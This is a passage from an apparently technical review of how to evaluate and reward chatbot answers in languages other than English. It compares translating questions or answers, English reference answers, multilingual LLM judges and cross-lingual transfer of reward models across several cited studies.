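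GPT-4o's instructions create a further difficulty because their first rule was that a good answer should be in the target language. A reward that gave lower scores to stray English replies would therefore agree with GPT-4o more often, regardless of how well it assessed the rest of the answer.

### One round of training with each reward

The training results are better evidence because each reward selected its own pairs. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting chatbot for one round with each of the three implicit rewards. GPT-4 then compared each resulting chatbot's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, a standard set of chatbot questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons the chatbot won. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a second measure, the length-controlled win rate, uses a regression to remove the effect of length.

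These are averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French, recomputed from the results for each language because the averages printed in the paper don't match them:

| Reward used for training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| English question with instruction, untouched answer | 20.7% | 15.5% |
| Question and answer both untouched | 18.6% | 12.5% |
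| English question, translated answer | 11.9% | 7.3% |

The English question beat the untouched question in every language on both measures. The untouched question achieved about three quarters of the English question's gain on the plain win rate, but only about a third on the length-controlled win rate. The length-controlled rate is the better guide because the chatbots wrote longer answers after training, and the one trained with the English question lengthened them least.

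The benefit of leaving everything untouched also differed by language, from 4.1 points in French to zero in German on the length-controlled measure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's initial ability in each language. But its starting scores in the four languages were all between 10.2% and 11.6%, which is a narrow range to base an explanation on, and each result comes from a single training run.

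English scores also depended on how the answers in other languages were graded, although the English pairs were the same in all three runs. The length-controlled win rate in English rose from 17.2% to 20.5% with the best reward and to 18.4% with the worst.

### Two rounds, and three harder languages

With the English-question reward, the average win rate over all five languages, including English, rose from 13.71% to 21.86% after the first round and to 26.43% after the second. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.27% to 16.52% and then to 18.24%, so the gain is only about half as large as the nearly 13 points in the uncontrolled figure. The chatbot's answers grew from about 1,700 characters to about 2,250.

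The answers would have grown longer without the length penalty. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small gains can add up over a long answer. Yang and colleagues set the penalty separately for each language so that preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. In a first round without the penalty, answers reached about 2,470 characters instead of 2,020, and the length-controlled win rate was 14.3% instead of 16.5%.

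Keeping the reference model fixed helped for a similar reason. When Yang and colleagues replaced it in the second round with the chatbot from the first, the answers were longer and the length-controlled win rate was 16.7% instead of 18.2%. They think that changing the reference lets the chatbot's developing quirks affect the reward.

The method also worked on Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.7% to 22.0%. It worked less well with KTO, a training method that uses separate good and bad answers instead of pairs. Scores on tests of knowledge and common sense barely changed, so the training did not make the chatbot forget facts.

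In a separate run, Yang and colleagues trained on English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai:

| Language | Win rate at start | After one round | After two rounds | Length-controlled, start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 10.3% to 23.2% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 3.0% to 7.9% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 2.6% to 3.2% |

Thai did better than any of the European languages. Swahili hardly improved once length was taken into account. The method can only choose among answers the chatbot already writes. If all ten Swahili answers are poor, training on the best of them doesn't help much, even with a better evaluator.

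Yang and colleagues used only the English-question reward for these three languages and did not check its accuracy in them. The results show that the loop can work in Thai and Bengali, but not that the English question was the reason, since leaving everything in Thai might have worked as well.

### Why the translated answers did so badly

In this experiment, the language model itself, which has 8 billion parameters, did the translation, with a prompt that only asked it to translate the text into English. The prompt did not include the question, which would have helped with ambiguous words. Yang and colleagues used Google Translate for the questions but did not try it on the answers. Their detailed comparison of the three rewards varies only the reward, and a longer set of comparisons in the appendix is against one of their earlier training methods, so neither isolates the effect of translation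 quality.

They suggest that translation distorted the meaning of the answers. That would explain an accuracy near 50%, but not why training did so much damage. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained three chatbots on randomly picked pairs, and the chatbots' length-controlled win rates on a similar test changed by between −1 and +3 points. Yang and colleagues' chatbot lost a third of its length-controlled win rate. The experiments differ in many ways, but a loss that large suggests that the reward consistently favoured something bad.

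Stray English replies are one possible explanation. If the chatbot gives one of its ten answers to a Spanish question in English, that answer needs no translation, while the other nine are translated into rough English. The reward is then computed from an English question and ten English answers, and the cleanest answer may well be the one a Spanish speaker would like least. Training would then push the chatbot towards English, and GPT-4 would mark it down. This fits the accuracy slightly below 50% in all four languages, and the fact that only English improved on the length-controlled measure. It is still a guess, since Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the preferred answers were in English. Discarding answers in the wrong language before scoring would be an easy way to test it.

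The implicit reward itself may also be part of the problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a small scoring layer to a language model. Even with the same data and underlying model, implicit rewards rely more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalize worse when the wording changes. A translator's odd phrasing might therefore disturb an implicit reward more than an explicit one. This can't be the full explanation, because untranslated Spanish answers are even further from the English preference data, and the same reward handled them better.

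The experiment is therefore good evidence against having a small model translate its own answers for an implicit reward, but it provides little evidence about pairing a strong translator with an ordinary reward model.

### Stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with a stronger chatbot or a better translator. The closest work is *CroCo*, in which Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested Yang and colleagues' finished model on a set of European language tests. It scored 4 to 10 points below EuroLLM-9B and 1 to 4 points below a newer model with only 3 billion parameters. But these models had different starting points and training data, and the tests mostly measure knowledge and comprehension. The low scores mainly reflect the age of Llama 3 and are no reason to think the reward was bad.

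An explicit reward model might also benefit less from an English question than an implicit one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested both kinds under controlled changes. In one test, the researchers trained evaluators on summaries of Reddit posts and applied them to summaries of news articles. In another, the questions stayed the same but different models wrote the answers. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one both times. If implicit reward models are especially sensitive to unfamiliar questions, replacing the question with a familiar English one helps them more than it helps explicit ones. LeVine and colleagues' explicit reward model gained little from an English question.

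Modern explicit reward models are also more accurate to begin with, which leaves less room for an English question to help. The one in *CroCo* was trained only on English preference data, but its underlying language model is multilingual, and it picked the better answer in 88% of pairs across 23 languages without translation. That figure isn't comparable with Yang and colleagues' 56%, because the pairs are probably easier to tell apart than ten samples from one chatbot.

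### Adding an English reference answer

A developer can also leave the question and answer unchanged and give the evaluator extra material in English, such as a reference answer. For the mayonnaise question, the evaluator would see the Spanish question, the Spanish answer and a good English explanation of how to rescue the sauce. It could then judge the answer partly by checking whether it matches the explanation.

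Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an LLM judge called Hercule that takes this approach, described in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*. Hercule takes the question and answer in the target language, plus a reference answer and marking scheme in English, and gives written feedback and a grade from 1 to 5. To make it, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on machine-translated examples in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu.

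The test set has 500 questions per language. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, aiming for an assigned grade, and people checked the results. Agreement with the intended grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.73 for Hercule and 0.64 for GPT-4o without special training. Hercule's average fell to 0.66 when it was trained without reference answers.

That gain combines the effects of the reference's information and its language. Doddapaneni and colleagues separated the two in French. Agreement was 0.67 with no reference, 0.73 with a French one and 0.75 with an English one, so most of the benefit came from having a reference. The main advantages of English were that references are easy to find and take up fewer tokens than text in scripts such as Telugu. The comparison covered only French, which Llama handles well, and the gap could be wider in a language it handles badly.

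The judge also has to use the reference. On hard reasoning questions, Hercule often ignored it and worked out its own solution. That solution was usually right in German or French but frequently wrong in the low-resource languages, where the reference would have been most useful.

Hercule also did reasonably well outside its own test set. On 100 questions per language, with answers from real chatbots, its grades correlated with native speakers' grades better than GPT-4o's did in Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, but worse in Hindi. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which presents a rival set of judges, objects that Hercule accepts only English references and that its benchmark consists of translated data.

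Sutawika and colleagues used English references during training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It saw two answers to a maths problem in the target language and had to decide which was closer to an English solution. They tested it on pairs built by joining the reasoning from one answer to the final result of another:

| Pair | With English reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning and result against wrong reasoning and result | 85.8% | 76.4% |
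| Right against wrong reasoning, both with the right result | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Right against wrong reasoning, both with the wrong result | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped most when neither answer had the right final result, which is common early in training in a language the model is weak in. When both answers had the right result, the reference made the judge slightly worse. Perhaps the matching results made both answers look close to the reference, so the judge gave less weight to the intermediate steps.

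The better judge produced only a slightly better chatbot. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 64.6% after training with the reference and 63.5% without it. Gains were largest on harder maths problems (3.2 points), but the version without the reference did better on one test of general knowledge. But the chatbot also earned points for correct final results and for staying in the right language, both of which a program can check, so the judge had less influence on its training.

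*CM-Align* ranks answers without a judge. The chatbot writes 30 English answers to each question, and the method takes the one that agrees best with the others as the reference. It then ranks the chatbot's answers in other languages by their similarity to that reference. For maths, it checks whether the final numbers match. For code, it measures how closely the two programs resemble each other. For general questions, it uses a multilingual embedding model to measure how close the texts are in meaning.

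This worked on all three kinds of task. On general questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 44% to 55% on average over seven languages. The measure of similarity had to suit the task, because two maths solutions can read almost identically but end in different answers. When Zhang and colleagues used closeness of meaning for maths problems as well, the smallest Llama model scored 57.8% on a maths benchmark, down from 58.8% before training. When they matched numbers instead, it scored 65.1%.

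General questions have the opposite problem, because two good answers can differ completely. If the English reference answer recommends a fresh yolk to rescue the mayonnaise, a good Spanish answer that recommends warm water looks less similar to it than one that mentions a yolk but gets the method wrong. Scoring against the English question doesn't penalize either remedy. A reference answer is therefore safest when there is only one right answer, and riskier for advice, opinion or anything that depends on where the reader lives.

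*CM-Align* also criticizes Yang and colleagues' reward, arguing that a model centred on English may score mixed-language pairs inaccurately. The objection is reasonable, but the paper's experiments don't test it, because they leave that reward out of the comparison.

### Borrowing English preferences without scoring the answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, avoid evaluating new answers in other languages altogether. Their method, CRPO, starts with English questions that already have a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-5 translates them, and the chatbot then trains on four answers to each translated question, ranked in this order:

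1. the preferred answer in the target language
2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

The ranking orders answers by quality and uses language to break ties. The training loss compares all the pairs and weights each mistake according to how far apart the two answers should be. When Lee and colleagues gave every pair the same weight, results dropped noticeably, which they attribute to a drift towards answering in English. Yang and colleagues' language instruction guards against the same drift.

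CRPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on the same translated data was largest in the languages where the chatbot was weakest. With Llama-3-8B, CRPO's length-controlled win rate against the chatbot before preference training was 62% in Chinese, compared with 60% for DPO. The rates were 62% and 46% in Swahili, and 54% and 35% in Bengali. With the older Llama-2-7B, CRPO's win rate stayed below 50% in both Swahili and Bengali, so preference training still made the chatbot worse overall in those languages.

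This method doesn't need an evaluator that can read Swahili, because it reuses the verdicts from English. But the chatbot learns from translations of other models' answers rather than from its own answers, and a verdict may no longer hold if translation changes the answer. If GPT-5 corrects a mistake while translating the rejected answer, for example, the chatbot learns to avoid an answer with nothing wrong with it. Lee and colleagues did not compare CRPO with Yang and colleagues' loop, although both start from 3,000 UltraFeedback questions and report results in Swahili and Bengali. Their win rates are against different opponents, so the published figures don't show which works better.

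## Translating the answer before judging it

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the reward for translated answers did no better than guessing, but a small model did the translating and an implicit reward did the scoring. Other researchers have tried better translators, ordinary LLM judges and text classifiers. The full pipeline has four steps:

1. Check that the answer is in the language the user expects.
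2. Translate the answer into English.
3. Pair the translation with an English version of the question.
4. Have the evaluator score that pair, and record the result as the score of the original answer.

Checking the language of each reply first keeps stray English replies from scoring well just because they need no translation. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) ran a language identifier on every reply and gave the lowest possible score to any in the wrong language, because their judge, GPT-3.5, sometimes missed the mismatch.

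### What disappears in translation

Suppose the chatbot gives this advice about the split mayonnaise:

> Ponga una gema fresca en un bol limpio y añade la salsa cortada poco a poco, sin dejar de batir.

A good translator might turn it into this:

> Put a fresh yolk in a clean bowl and add the split sauce little by little, whisking all the time.

The Spanish answer has two faults that don't appear in the English translation. It uses "gema", which means a gemstone, instead of "yema", and it switches from formal address in "ponga" to informal in "añade". The translator corrected the first fault by guessing the intended word. It could not preserve the second because English uses the same verb form for formal and informal address.

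Translation can change what the evaluator has to go on in at least four ways:

- It replaces the policy's style with the translator's. The evaluator can no longer tell whether the Spanish was fluent or suitably polite.
- It repairs mistakes, as with "gema".
- It adds mistakes, as when "yema" becomes "bud".
- It changes the length. This matters if the evaluator favours long answers and the translator shortens one answer more than the other.

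Language models are good at repairing mistakes when they translate, which normally helps the audience but can hide those mistakes from an evaluator. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example from speech translation. A speech recognizer wrote that certain groups "aim to kill innocence". Llama 3 translated this into German as killing innocent people, which is surely what the speaker said. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system, kept "innocence", which is the version an evaluator would need to find the mistake.

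A developer can ask for a faithful translation. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) told the translator to preserve every factual, mathematical and formatting error, and any failure to follow the instructions. An automatic check still flagged 19 of the 419 translated items because the text had become much shorter or the count of numbers had changed a lot. Some of those changes were probably harmless, such as converted units, but no bilingual person checked the rest for errors that had disappeared in translation.

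### What a faithful translation could gain

Yin made those translations for a test called Judge-LS. It starts from LLMBar, a benchmark in which each item has an instruction, two answers and a label for the answer that objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the instructions and answers into Chinese, and four LLM judges compared the answers in both languages. Ties count as half right:

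| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

Perfectly translating the Chinese items would raise the figures from those in the second column to those in the first, a gain of 3 to 6 points.

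The gain would probably be smaller in practice. As in LeVine and colleagues' experiment, the English texts were the originals, so they contain no translation errors, while any errors GPT-4.1 Mini made in translating them into Chinese would lower the judges' Chinese accuracy. Part of the gain also comes from the English instruction, which query rewriting would provide without changing the answers.

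The changed verdicts are weaker evidence of a language problem than the loss of accuracy, which was statistically significant for all four judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed between 9% and 15% of the English verdicts, about as many as changing the language did. The published rates also imply that about a third of the changes in correctness went from wrong in English to right in Chinese.

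The judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones in English, but they showed no preference for English itself. When Yin had them compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and most of the remaining verdicts favoured the Chinese.

Unlike query rewriting, translating the answer also gives the evaluator a question and an answer in the same language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked an LLM judge against human reviewers on short factual answers in six languages. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 91.5% of answers in the same language as the question and 84.5% of answers in a different language.

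That comparison rests on only about 100 same-language answers. The mixed pairs may also have been harder to judge because the models did not always answer in the language the researchers requested. They complied only 61% of the time, and the judge agreed with people less often on answers in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. Such answers are probably more common when the model has to switch languages.

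### A direct test against human scores

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested translation more directly. They collected more than a million scores from four open-weight judges, using nine kinds of prompt and text in 27 languages. Where human scores existed, they compared the judges' ranking with the human one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

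The average correlation was 0.321 when the judge translated the text into English before scoring it. It was 0.422 when the judge scored the untranslated text with English instructions, and 0.366 when the instructions were in the language of the text.

These averages cover three datasets, and two of them contain only English text, which needs no translation into English. The third has translations from English into 11 African languages, with human quality scores. These are the correlations on that dataset alone:

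| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then score | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| English instructions, untouched text | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the language of the text | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |

Translating the answer first was worse than using English instructions for all four judges, by 0.08 to 0.13, and it was the worst of the three options for three of them.

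But this dataset is about the hardest possible test of the method, because the texts were translations and the judges had to consider their accuracy, fluency and terminology. Translating a clumsy Swahili text back into English hides the clumsiness, and if the text uses the wrong Swahili term, the judge may well restore the right English one. Much of what the human graders were scoring is therefore lost before the judge gives its score.

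The judges also had no separate translator. Mehrabi and colleagues told each judge to "mentally translate" the text, write down its understanding in English and score that. The judges did worse even though the prompt still contained the original text, the English source and a reference translation. Their own rough translations may have distracted them from this better evidence. A dedicated translator might have made fewer errors, but using one would also have removed the original from the prompt.

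They did not try this prompt on question answering or mathematics, where mistakes of substance matter most and translation has the best chance of helping. They used it on summaries, but the only summaries with human scores were in English. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to translate a text when judging its wording, but weak evidence about whether to translate when judging substance, such as when choosing between two explanations of why mayonnaise splits.

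Translating first made the judges' average scores for translations and summaries vary less from language to language than either of the other two prompts did. A developer who checked only for consistency between languages would therefore have preferred the prompt that matched human graders worst.

### When translated and direct judging agree

Two other groups compared judging translated answers with judging the originals and found little difference. Kew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 1 to 6, first in the original language and then in English translation, paired with the original English questions. The two sets of scores had very similar distributions in most languages. In languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Russian and Korean, the untranslated answers got slightly higher scores. Kew and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge was too generous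 in those languages, which fits earlier findings by others. A translator that made the answers slightly worse would have produced the same pattern. Kew and colleagues chose to judge the originals, which was cheaper and avoided translation errors.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, made the opposite choice. They described 144 situations in which a government restricts a human right, put them to chatbots in eight languages, and translated the replies into English. GPT-4.1 then graded each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). As a check, they had Gemma 3 27B grade replies both in translation and in the original language. The results were close in most languages.

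Zulu was the exception. In translation, the Zulu replies seemed to endorse the restrictions more, and their grades were more extreme. The scenarios also changed more when translated into Zulu and back than they did with any other language. Some of the endorsement that Samway and colleagues measured in Zulu may therefore come from the translator.

This evidence favours translation in well-resourced languages, at least for questions as broad as whether a reply supports a policy. If two methods give the same verdict on 95% of answers, their accuracies can't differ by more than 5 points, and a developer can choose the cheaper one. But both could still be wrong 40% of the time. The same judge scored both versions in these experiments, so the same gaps in its knowledge applied to both.

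Similar score distributions are even weaker evidence. Suppose direct judging gives half the answers a 5 and the other half a 2, and judging the translations swaps those scores. The distributions are identical, but the two methods disagree about every answer.

Yeom and colleagues found that a lenient LLM judge hid most of the gap between chatbots' accuracy in English and in Hindi. On MMMLU, a professionally translated multiple-choice test, the judge put their accuracy only 3.8 points lower on Hindi questions than on English ones, but checking the chosen options against the answer key showed a gap of 19.8 points. In a sample of answers across all six languages, the judge accepted 66% and human reviewers accepted 38%. The chatbots aren't responsible for all of the larger gap, because the reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 question versions they checked. Often the answer options no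 longer matched the originals.

Determining which method is right requires trusted labels. Samway and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of two people on 100 replies. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same grade as one person 80% of the time and as the other 62% of the time, while the two people matched each other 56% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about GPT-4.1 as a judge, but Gemma did the comparison between languages.

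### Translation in content moderation

The best results for translation come from content moderation. English has good detectors of abusive text, but languages such as Amharic and Kannada have few. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compares classifying posts directly with translating them into English first. It covers 17 languages and uses only text that people wrote and labelled, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the experiments above.

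The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Translation had the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test, but in only 3 of 7 when a direct classifier was trained on the same kind, such as French social media posts for both.

These counts compare the best translated pipeline with the best direct classifier. This favours translation, because combining four translators with several English classifiers gave it more chances to do well on the test data. When both routes used the same multilingual classifier, which removes part of this advantage, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

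The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge and had the same model translate. Translating first was slightly better overall and better in 6 of the 7 low-resource languages. When Yang and colleagues had a model of this size translate for itself, the results were terrible. One likely reason for the difference is that toxic text is usually still recognizably toxic in rough English, while the choice between two decent answers can depend on a single word.

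Translation helped small classifiers most in languages with plenty of text online, and better translations helped more, but it helped the Llama judge most in low-resource languages. Both translation and direct judging get worse when a language has little text, so the benefit depends on which worsens faster. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which a noisy translator is worth using if the evaluator is bad enough without it.

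Mikel Artetxe and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in 2023 for other kinds of text classification. According to *Translate, then Detect*, they found that translating the text before classifying it was competitive as long as the translation was good enough.

In moderation, translation can also fail because chatbots trained to be safe sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. A classifier that received a polite refusal instead of the translation would find nothing toxic in it, so the toxic text could go unnoticed. Training Llama further on translation data reduced refusals in every language. Human reviewers checked a sample of the texts it had originally refused and found that the retrained model had translated every one. A developer who has a model translate a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests could run into the same refusals.

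According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a translator can also add toxic content or hide it, and the problem is likely to be worst with dialects, complex word forms and posts that mix languages.

### Judging several translations

A developer can also have the judge score an answer in several languages and then resolve the disagreements. Fu and Lu call their version of this SEMJ, for "self-evolving multilingual judge". It works like this:

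1. The judge translates the question and answer into several other languages, four in the main experiments.
2. It judges each version separately and gives a reason.
3. If fewer than 80% of the pairs of verdicts match, it reads all the verdicts and reasons and judges again.
4. It stops when enough pairs match, or after three rounds.

With four verdicts, a single dissenter brings the share of matching pairs down to 50%, so the 80% rule amounts to requiring unanimity.

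Fu and Lu tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge. It had to decide whether answers were correct, and chance is 50%:

| Test | One verdict | Majority vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
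| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

On a sixth test, a translation version of Wino-X, all four methods stayed near 50%. Across the six tests, SEMJ scored an average of 3.7 points higher than a single verdict. Reconsidering in one language gained 1.4 points, so more than a third of SEMJ's benefit may come from having the judge reconsider.

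The majority vote did surprisingly badly, falling to chance accuracy on the first two tests. Translation may be responsible on Wino-X. In one item, a bag rips when a boy puts a toy in it "because it was too flimsy", and the judge has to decide whether the last "it" means the bag. In German, the pronoun has to agree with either the bag or the toy, so the translator has to choose between them before the judge sees the sentence. If the translator chooses wrongly, a correct answer becomes incorrect.

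Fu and Lu argue that verdicts in different languages contain complementary information, because the chance that at least one verdict is right rises faster with extra languages than with extra samples in one language. This is weak evidence when the verdicts are yes/no. Four coin flips include at least one right answer 94% of the time, so a noisier set of verdicts also does well on this measure. SEMJ also beat reconsidering in one language on all six tests, which is stronger evidence for their view.

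The method also helps stronger judges. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each gained between 2 and 3 points on the two tests that Fu and Lu tried. Fu and Lu compared each judge only with its own single verdicts, so the gain from translation alone is unknown.

SEMJ needs four translations and up to a dozen verdicts for each answer, which is a lot for training runs that score millions of answers. With more than three rounds, the verdicts in different languages continued to converge but accuracy fell.

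### When translation is worth trying

Translation is most likely to help when the translator is much better in the language than the evaluator is. The moderation results and the trouble with Zulu both suggest this. Having another language model check the translations is risky. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* criticizes a study that used a model to check human translations into low-resource languages, citing evidence that such checks are unreliable unless the model is given examples.

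Translation is reasonable when the criterion concerns what the answer says, such as whether advice about mayonnaise would work, whether a reply supports a curfew or whether a post is abusive. It is a poor way to judge whether the original Spanish is natural or suitably polite. A developer who cares about both can score the content in English and have a Spanish speaker, or an evaluator that is reliable in Spanish, check the style of the original.

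Finally, the translation has to preserve the errors that matter. A recommendation to pour in more oil is likely to come through intact, but "gema" probably won't. A developer can test this by planting errors in good Spanish answers, translating the answers, and having a bilingual reader count how many errors remain. The test should use the kinds of errors the chatbot makes, because a translator that preserves wrong numbers may still correct every wrong word.

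## Leaving the text alone or retraining the evaluator

Translating questions or answers is worthwhile only if the evaluator does badly without it. Many evaluators trained on English preferences already rank Spanish answers well, because the underlying language model was trained on plenty of Spanish text. If an evaluator ranks them poorly, a developer can train it further and leave the questions and answers as they are.

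### English preferences against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, asked whether a reward model for Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese should be trained on preferences in that language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference examples into each language. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual chatbots, and tested the models on translations of RewardBench.

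The English-trained reward models were more accurate in all four languages, by an average of 4.8 points when the starting chatbot was Llama-3.2-3B and 3.2 points when it was Qwen2.5-3B. The advantage varied a lot by type of question:

| Category | Average advantage of English training | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.0 points | −14.0 to +7.6 |
| Harder chat | 1.9 points | −1.6 to +6.8 |
| Safety | 2.4 points | +0.2 to +4.5 |
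| Reasoning | 11.7 points | +3.2 to +26.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the overall advantage comes from the Reasoning category, which in RewardBench consists of maths and program code. Code looks much the same whatever language the user speaks, and a translator can easily break it. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training on examples that translation had not damaged.

The big exception is Chinese chat, where the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, not far above guessing, while the one trained on translated Chinese scored 68.7%. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 58.7% with English training and 69.8% with translated Chinese. The English-trained models still had the higher average in Chinese across all four categories, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the problem with chat.

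Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a larger Qwen chatbot. The English-trained reward model produced a better chatbot than the reward model trained in the target language for Spanish, Italian and Korean. For Chinese, the two chatbots were equally good.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human-rated summaries in one language and used it to pick the best of several summaries in another, testing every pairing of six languages. PaLM 2, the LLM judge, rated the chosen summaries above the chatbot's ordinary ones 58.8% of the time. When they instead translated the rating data and trained a new reward model for the target language, the figure was 57.5%. The difference is small, but reuse also requires less training, since one reward model can serve every language.

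A reward model borrowed from another language sometimes beat one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the borrowed model's flaws are harder to exploit. For example, a chatbot writing in Spanish can learn to use any stock phrases that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it will rarely write the German phrases that a German reward model overrates.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Wu and colleagues predicted each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when the model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. This difference fits the idea that reward models rely more on particular words in their own language, but it is small.

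### Why English training carries over

Hong and colleagues think that English training works because it does the least damage to what the starting chatbot already knows. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its final internal state for each, which is a long list of numbers. They stacked the five lists into a matrix and computed

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}$$

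where the σs are the matrix's singular values, largest first. If all five states point in the same direction, f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to each other, f is 0.2. A rise in f during training means that the model is losing distinctions between the languages.

The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the starting chatbots, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The effect was stronger in Llama, which also lost more accuracy from training on translated data.

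This is a correlation across a handful of models. All the non-English training data was machine-translated, so the damage could come from the translation rather than the language. Preferences that Korean speakers wrote and labelled in Korean might do less harm.

### Accuracy by language

In 2024 even good evaluators did much worse in other languages than in English. Hong and colleagues tested two existing reward models and two LLM judges that scored 87% to 90% in English. These evaluators scored 79% to 83% in Spanish and Italian, 72% to 76% in Korean and 70% to 74% in Chinese.

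The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues covers more languages. These are averages over its chat and safety questions:

| Language | Four reward models | Four LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 86% |
| Spanish | 89% | 84% |
| Korean | 87% | 81% |
| Chinese | 86% | 82% |
| Hindi | 84% | 82% |
| Hebrew | 80% | 79% |

These figures leave out reasoning and the harder chat questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results. The averages also hide some bad failures. On chat, one reward model fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, while another scored 98% in English and 97% in Hebrew. A developer who needs a Hebrew evaluator would gain far more by switching from the first model to the second than was gained in any translation experiment in the earlier sections.

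Newer evaluators do better. In *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues found that the LLM judge Qwen3.6-35B averaged 90.8% over 23 languages, while their reward model averaged 88%. They report 81.1% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

Those results all come from M-RewardBench, the multilingual version of RewardBench, or from similar translations. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench's translations as professional human work, but according to *mR3* (2025), which presents a set of multilingual reward models, Google Translate produced them and people filtered them. If *mR3* is right, translation caused part of the gap between English and Hebrew.

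The benchmark also provides little evidence about the languages where help is most needed. *Lost in Translation* classes none of the benchmark's 23 languages as low-resource, and it added Kazakh for that reason. An average of 88% is a good reason to leave Spanish answers alone, but a developer can infer almost nothing from it about Telugu or Swahili.

### Judges that agree with people in every language

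One result seems to contradict the decline. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had three small LLM judges score translations from 1 to 5 and compared their average score with that of three professional linguists. The correlation was 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for medium-resource languages and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Fu and Liu, by contrast, found that judges' verdicts in different languages agreed poorly.

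In *M-GATE*, a model translated an English sentence into Tigrinya and back, and the judges compared the two English sentences without seeing the Tigrinya. This form of output transformation kept them in their competent domain whichever language came in between. A bad translation can still lead back to the right English sentence, and the linguists also saw only the English, so the correlation can't show whether the Tigrinya was any good.

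The rubric also made the task easier. Its only criterion was whether the meaning survived, and for most sentences it stated that meaning. For the hardest sentences, it included examples of answers that would score 5, 3 and 1.

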